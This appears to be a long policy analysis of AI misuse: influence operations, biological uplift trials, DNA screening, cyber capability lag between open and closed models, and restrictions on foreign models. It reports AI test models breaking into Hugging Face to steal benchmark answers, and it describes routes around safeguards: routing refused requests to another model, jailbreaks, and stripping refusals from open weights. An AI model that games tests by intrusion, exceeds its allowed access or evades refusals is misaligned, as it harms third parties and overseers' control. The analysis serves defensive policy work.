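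OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo describes the operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The evidence supports this description better than any claim that AI was essential. Many of the tactics need only staff and fake accounts, and the public record does not establish how much the privately run models contributed.

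Enforcement against offenders is the weak layer here, because the offender appears to be part of the state. China requires public AI services to act against users who break the law, but this rule offers little protection from the police and does not cover models that the police run on their own computers.

Bans by a single company have limited effect on influence operations. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a covert network, probably Russian, had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban and was writing prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose operators used ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins and to manage activity on several platforms. They also used it to polish work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Closing such accounts can therefore bring useful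 intelligence even when the operation continues elsewhere.

### The weak layer in each case

The ratings below concern how well the evidence supports the account of what happened, not how serious the harm is.

| Harm | Route | Weak layer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages (KT, SCRM Champion) | Reseller passing requests to closed models | Seller | Strong on what the tools did; moderate on which models they used |
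| Monitoring of scam workers (CloudSeven) | Product with connections to more than 20 models and providers | Seller; marketplace vetting | Strong that it could call the models; weak on which ones it used |
| Live face swapping (Haotian AI) | Product marketed to scammers | Seller | Strong that it can work, from one test; moderate on the scale of sales |
| Sexual images of children | Mainly downloaded image models and add-ons | Developer, distributor and gaps in criminal law | Strong on the preference in dark-web forums; weak on total volume |
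| Covert propaganda (CopyCop) | Modified open-weight model on private servers, with state support | Distributor; enforcement in Russia | Strong on private hosting; weak on the exact model |
| Repression of critics in China and abroad | State-linked user of ChatGPT and privately run Chinese models | Enforcement, because the state is the likely offender | Moderate to strong on the operations; weak on how much AI contributed |

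## Judging the biological risk without a recorded attack

Investigators of fraud and hacking have real cases to study, but as of early December 2026 the public record appeared to contain no biological weapons attack carried out with AI's help. Volz wrote in the New York Times in September that examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

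The lack of attacks is weak evidence of safety. Models with expert-level knowledge of biology have existed for roughly two years. If AI-assisted attacks happened once every ten years on average, two years would pass without one about 82% of the time (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). A single attack could also do enormous damage, so even a low probability matters.

Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT and similar models about dangerous pathogens, and that in several cases the models gave detailed instructions. Some of these users may have been curious or testing the chatbot, and making a weapon takes much more than instructions.

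Anthropic has described five more worrying cases. All involved working scientists who reached Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. One platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Its developer built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Before releasing one version, the developer ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The feature is direct evidence of displacement, though nobody has established that the research was malicious. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

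Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, went further than the company's evidence when he described the scientists as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

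### Three questions for an assessor

Without attacks to count, an assessor has to ask how much a particular model would help someone attempt one:

- Does the model know what a novice lacks?
- Does it help people perform better than an ordinary web search does?
- Do its safeguards hold once someone has downloaded it?

Leading models clearly have the relevant biological knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test of practical virology problems on which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. According to The Next Web, SaferAI placed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks.

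Establishing whether a person can use that knowledge is much harder. Researchers call the benefit "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet.

### Trials with and without AI

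Most early trials were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants, and a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift. Two larger trials that appeared in February 2026 had very different results.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on biology problems done at a computer. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, and they were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting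 the most out of the models. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online.

The other trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

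The AI group did better on some intermediate measures. In this group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

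So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

Specialists had expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the group forecast that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

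The two trials' different results suggest that success at answering biology questions is a poor guide to success at laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

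Neither trial measured the full danger. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, which an offender would have to obtain, and by not asking anyone to carry out the whole process. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025, and the novices had only four hours of training in using them. The researchers had the companies' safety filters switched off, so the trial is closer to private use of an open-weight model than to use through an ordinary subscription.

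GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. It recommends running them every six months and starting to design trials with experts, though these would be considerably harder to run.

Developers also run smaller trials before a release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices wrote plans using either Beam, the company's open-weight model, or Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistically significant results. Even a finding that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3 would mean only that releasing Beam would add little to the existing danger, which could still be serious.

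### What happens to the safeguards

CAISI put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2. The model answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, whether or not the testers used a public jailbreak. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as they had with hacking requests. CAISI published the rates only as charts. It measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong answers would look dangerous on this test.

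Whatever the model's score, someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so the safeguards can't be relied on. Hosted models are not secure either. Of the participants whom Zhang and colleagues asked, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In one of Anthropic's cases, however, filters on the stronger models limited a researcher to the company's weakest ones, which gave mainly clerical help.

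#### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers can remove hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns their contents. This safeguard is more durable than training the model to refuse, because an offender who removes the refusals still has a model that lacks the knowledge. To add that knowledge, the offender would have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

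Casper and colleagues' review of the evidence includes a 2025 experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered a model's training data in several stages, using less than 1% of the computing power they then spent on training. Filtering significantly reduced the model's knowledge of topics related to biological risk, and this safeguard was more resistant to later tampering than ordinary refusals. O'Brien also co-wrote the review, so it is not a fully independent assessment.

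The filter in that experiment also discarded many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to legitimate biologists. Another team found one version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues find it hard to explain why the results differ, because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic. Researchers also don't know whether larger models need stricter filters, or whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless documents.

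Filtering can't help with models that are already public, and a filtered model might still be able to use hazardous text that a user gives it. Developers also have to be willing to filter, although Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training shows that some Chinese developers will accept a less capable model. A regulator assessing a foreign open-weight model should therefore ask what the developer filtered out and whether anyone has tried to train it back in.

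### Screening DNA orders

Carrying out a biological plan eventually requires physical material. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, and some have benchtop machines that make it on site. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks each order for dangerous sequences and verifies the customer. Screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, so it avoids many of the problems of controlling foreign models.

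Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists had first built a virus chemically. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

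- Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must run orders above a minimum length through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- The companies that operate the software must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
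- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. These penalties work only on people who want federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers outside the scheme. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that companies that screen have had to compete with those that don't.

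*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further weaknesses that American experts identified. The policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks some of the key wording is too vague to prevent evasion. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time.

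Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to regulate synthesis, and the House also has a bill. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter calling for compulsory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers' support carries more weight because they would bear the cost, although the careful ones would also gain from a rule that bound their competitors.

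American law alone would not cover foreign suppliers that sell elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the European Commission had proposed a law that included screening. Analysts should check whether each initiative is binding and in force before relying on it. Hopkins expects that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to the American market, which would spread the practice without a treaty. Suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive.

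Even the campaigners' target could leave some suppliers without full screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the funder Sentinel Bio's goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want suppliers' practices kept secret enough that an offender cannot easily tell who would let an order through. Otherwise, a determined buyer could go to a supplier that does not screen both.

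### Are skill and materials the real limit?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Experts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, say that chatbots alone do not make complex biological weapons easy to produce, because the work still takes specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated practice. The laboratory trial supports this view. About 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. If the sceptics are right, governments would gain more from controlling materials than from trying to restrict models.

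A counterargument is that these obstacles protect mainly against novices, and that AI may be lowering some of them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly run biological design software on their own, so more people can use such software. Experts can use the same agents to test far more designs. In a few early projects, AI has directed experiments while people did the physical work, and laboratories may eventually automate that work too.

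The scientists in Anthropic's cases were already trained, and some appeared to have access to laboratories and dangerous material. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, including the experimental design, in about an hour. This saved skilled labour but does not show that the experiments would have worked. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer say this about its current models.

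The sceptics therefore have the better evidence on novices using mid-2025 models, but there is hardly any trial evidence on trained biologists using current models. The novice trials do not measure what a new open-weight model could do for a state programme or a skilled group with its own laboratory. DNA screening may not stop such a group. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whose comments 王 relays from the journal Science, points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

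## Estimating how long defenders have and using the time

Defenders need time to prepare for an attack, whether by stocking a hospital or repairing software. For hacking, researchers can estimate how much time defenders have. The most capable models in hacking tests have consistently been closed-weight, so their developers can limit who uses them. That limit loses most of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. Capability lag is the number of months between a closed-weight model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

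### How researchers measure the lag

Testers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving an open model a set of tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and subtracting the closed model's release date from the open model's. The main estimate for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

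The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws, cryptography and working out how a program operates without its source code. Eighteen suited technical people with no security background, and eight usually required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

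The second kind of test used long simulated attacks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leaders in hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on this test must have been longer than seven months.

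The estimated lag of 4 to 7 months combines GLM-5.2's results on short tasks and long attacks, so the range is not a margin of error. GLM-5.2 was the best open model AISI had tested. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

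### Why the estimates differ

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months, so the general lag had grown slightly while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking had shrunk.

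In October 2026 Epoch estimated a longer lag for hacking alone. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open models on this version.

| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
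| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

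Epoch's two 2026 figures seem to suggest that hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. CAISI's results suggest the opposite. According to NIST, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. The choice of tests probably affects these results more than any real difference between the two kinds of ability.

Epoch's hacking figure is longer than AISI's largely because Epoch counts back from mid-October, when it published the comparison, rather than from late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released on 5 March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released on 23 April). Those two models were roughly six to seven months old in mid-October but about four to six months old when Z.ai released the weights,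 which agrees with AISI's figure.

The time between releases indicates how long a new ability stays under its developer's control. The gap on a given day indicates how far behind an attacker with an open model is, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Another method rates hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. It put GLM-5, released in February 2026, 5.7 months behind, according to a summary of the newsletter Import AI on 4o4-ai. Four months is the safer assumption for planning, because defenders lose less by preparing too early than too late.

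### Checking the lag against the April 2026 models

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would catch up between August and November 2026. At the lag AISI measured in 2025, they would catch up between October 2026 and February 2027.

AISI measured how quickly open models matched abilities that closed models had reached by February. It warned that open models might not repeat the April jump at the same speed, or at all.

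An open model came close to matching Mythos Preview near the start of the window. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but other testers' results broadly support it. The Japanese institute's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was a few points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. On Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 was two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview.

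Open models were further behind on long attacks than on writing exploits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. Kimi K3 completed it only once in UK AISI and CAISI's joint test in July, and GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. The forecast was roughly right for writing exploits, but by October no open model had clearly matched the April models at long attacks. An analyst using the lag should say whether it refers to an open model's first success or to equal reliability, since the two can be months apart.

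Closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch's index by 23 October. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one of similar ability would arrive between late February and late May 2027, or earlier if the lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI's warning applies to this calculation too.

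The lag also doesn't apply to hackers who get round the safeguards on closed models or steal other people's access, because they don't have to wait for an open model.

### What to do with the time

Governments and companies can use this time without any foreign government's consent. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for frontier models, which they expected to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes, 2026). Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* lists faster patching, stronger access controls and readiness for incidents as the main requests. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organisations across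 Canada.

Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, takes the statement to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep malicious actors from getting these abilities. The estimated lag of months is consistent with that reading.

#### Early access for defenders

A developer can lengthen the window for defenders by giving them a new model before anyone else gets access, because the time before public release adds to the lag. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

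Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser shows how much access to a capable model can help defenders. In an earlier collaboration, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. After Mozilla got Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla finished this work four months before GLM-5.3's weights became public, but few organisations have comparable engineers or as much control over their software.

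Finding flaws faster also creates work for everyone who has to install the fixes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview appeared. In October, people began calling a wave of critical disclosures "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency responders were strained. He thinks this may mean the system is working, because more people are now repairing software.

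Foreign developers sometimes help defenders too. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights and let vetted security partners test the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is short compared with the lag, and defenders in other countries can't count on a developer to do this again.

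#### Faster patching

A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers is called the patch gap. Exploiting flaws during this gap used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

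*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model. Using only information available when each Firefox version came out, the model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than 48 hours, and the quickest took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, although they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests.

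The experiment's attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 more in computing. The researchers do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. That is fast by past standards but slower than a two-day attack. For one flaw, a rough measure of the exposure is:

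days exposed = days from published fix to update + days to install the update − days to build an attack

Suppose a fix is public for 7 days before the update ships, an organisation takes 14 days to install it, and an attacker needs 2 days to develop an attack from the fix. The organisation is exposed for 19 days (7 + 14 − 2). If it installs updates within a day, the exposure falls to 6 days, and only the software maker can shorten it further. An organisation can use this formula with the installation time of its slowest important system, not its average.

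An organisation that takes 60 days to install an update still has time to clear its existing backlog within a four-month capability lag. But once an open model can turn fixes into attacks, the same organisation will be exposed for weeks each time a new fix appears. It therefore needs to use those four months to shorten its patch gap permanently, as well as to clear the backlog.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the public release sooner, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. Keeping fixes private will be especially hard for open-source projects, because they normally develop in public.

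#### Checks against impersonation

Stronger identity checks are more urgent because convincing impersonation tools, such as the face-swapping program Haotian AI, are already on sale. Defenders would gain nothing by delaying these checks until the next open model is released.

A bank or finance department should not treat a face or voice as proof of identity when someone asks for a payment, a password reset or new account details. Staff can call back on a number already on file, and a second person can approve large transfers. These checks don't depend on spotting a fake face or voice, so they should remain useful as fakes improve. They fail if the criminal controls the number on file or has an accomplice inside the organisation.

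Computer accounts need similar protection, because an attacker with a stolen password or access key can impersonate a legitimate user or program. A stolen key does less damage if it expires quickly and opens only the systems a program needs. Stolen keys were part of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face breach

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an AI agent broke into the model repository Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials, moved through several internal systems and reached some internal datasets. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models or software. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

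The responders then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done. They first sent it to leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

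Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. With AI agents analysing the log, the team reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, and suggested it was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The models had searched for the test answers and taken them from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams.

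Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, so it was not malicious use. It is still useful evidence about defence, because responders to a deliberate attack would have had to send the same kind of material to the same services.

#### What it shows about restricting open models

Restricting open models can take a working tool away from defenders during an emergency. A rule that stopped American companies from running Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using the one it did. The responders could not have got past the closed models' safeguards by explaining their purpose, and they had no time to wait for a provider to approve them.

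Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, emphasises that the usual roles were reversed, with an American model attacking and a Chinese one helping the defence. But the responders needed a capable model, from any country, that would analyse attack data. A suitable American open model might have worked, as might a closed model whose developer had approved Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI granted access afterwards, which suggests that advance approval was practical.

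This single incident does not show that the benefits of open models outweigh the harm. The responders benefited from a model that would handle attack material, which is equally useful to a criminal. Hugging Face also depends on open models for its business, though it cautioned that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Not every victim could have done the same. GLM-5.2 is very large, and a hospital or small company is unlikely to have the equipment or staff to run it during an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. Organisations that can't do this can instead get approval from a closed-model provider beforehand. They would also need to test the service with real attack logs, since approval does not guarantee that the filters will let the logs through.

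## Restricting foreign models at release, hosting and purchase

Faster patching and stronger identity checks help defend against attackers regardless of which model they use. A government can also act against a specific foreign model by discouraging or forbidding people in its own country from buying, hosting or distributing it. American officials and companies have argued over such measures since July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Much of the argument concerns espionage, dependence on Chinese suppliers and the copying of American technology, so a proposal may achieve its main purpose and still do little against criminals.

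### Six tools, from mildest to strictest

#### Published warnings

A warning is not binding, so it works only if buyers, insurers and auditors act on it. It causes lawful users little trouble beyond some embarrassment. The main American example is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI released in September 2026. CyberScoop reports that it accuses Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models, so it concerns the developers' conduct rather than criminal use of the resulting models. A determined offender can ignore any warning, and a published finding that a model rarely refuses may even help an offender choose which model to use.

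The US government could go further and require companies to disclose which Chinese models they use. The Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule would show officials which models are used lawfully, but criminals would not comply with it.

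#### Procurement bans

A procurement ban binds government agencies and the companies that sell to them. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) describes a list of 188 Chinese companies that the Pentagon may no longer contract with directly. But a contractor can download Alibaba's Qwen models without a contract with Alibaba, so the ban does not necessarily keep those models out.

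*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress to restrict foreign models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers and covers derivatives of their models, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions. Neither proposal was law in mid-October. By then, the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's version had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

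Purchasing rules can also exclude American open models by accident. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed an AI contract clause whose duties would extend to the model's publisher. Nvidia objected that an open model's publisher may have no relationship with the government and so cannot meet those duties (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which supplies AI platforms to the government, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control.

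These bans may protect official systems from a flawed or compromised model, but they do not directly affect offenders, who do not sell to the government.

#### Safety tests before domestic hosting

A testing rule would bar companies that host models for customers from offering one until it had passed an assessment. American hosts have disclosed little testing of Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says Microsoft is the only major provider to publicly claim it specifically tested one, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves the assessment to the customer.

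The burden on lawful users would depend largely on how long they had to wait. The essay's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The author estimates that $60 million a year would pay for robust testing, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

A pass applies only to the version the testers examined. A host could later offer a copy with the refusals removed, so the rule would have to cover modified versions too. Offenders who relied on a domestic host would lose access to models that failed, but those with private servers or a foreign host could still use them.

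#### Liability for hosts

A government can make hosts liable for harm instead of approving models in advance. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. No host can honestly guarantee security, so many would probably have dropped the models. The order, as Axios describes it, dealt with breaches, which are a different problem from customers using the models to commit crimes.

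A liability rule aimed at misuse would need to cover what the host controls: checking who its customers are, keeping records and responding to signs of abuse. Palantir's objection is reasonable when applied to the hidden behaviour of somebody else's model, but much weaker when applied to these duties. Lawful customers would face higher prices and have less privacy, and small hosts might leave the market.

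This could hamper an offender who wants a ready-made service. It would be less effective against someone who rents bare servers and installs the model themselves, because the server company may not know what is running on them.

#### Removal from repositories

The United States could order Hugging Face and GitHub, which are American companies, to take a model down. A repository can find exact copies by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, but retraining or compressing a model changes the fingerprint. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Removing the whole family would require a way to recognise the derivatives, and would break lawful products that download Qwen models from the site. An offender could still use a copy downloaded before the removal, or find one on a foreign repository.

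#### Trade blacklisting

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. It mainly restricts exporters, and the example of Z.ai suggests that listing a Chinese laboratory does not cut off American access to its models. Z.ai is on the list as Zhipu, yet American cloud companies have hosted its models, and the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated them. A source told Axios, however, that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off this access.

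The listing did not stop Z.ai from releasing a model with strong hacking capabilities either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, notes that NIST called the company's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The listing may still have made Z.ai's work slower or more expensive, but nobody knows what the company would have released without it.

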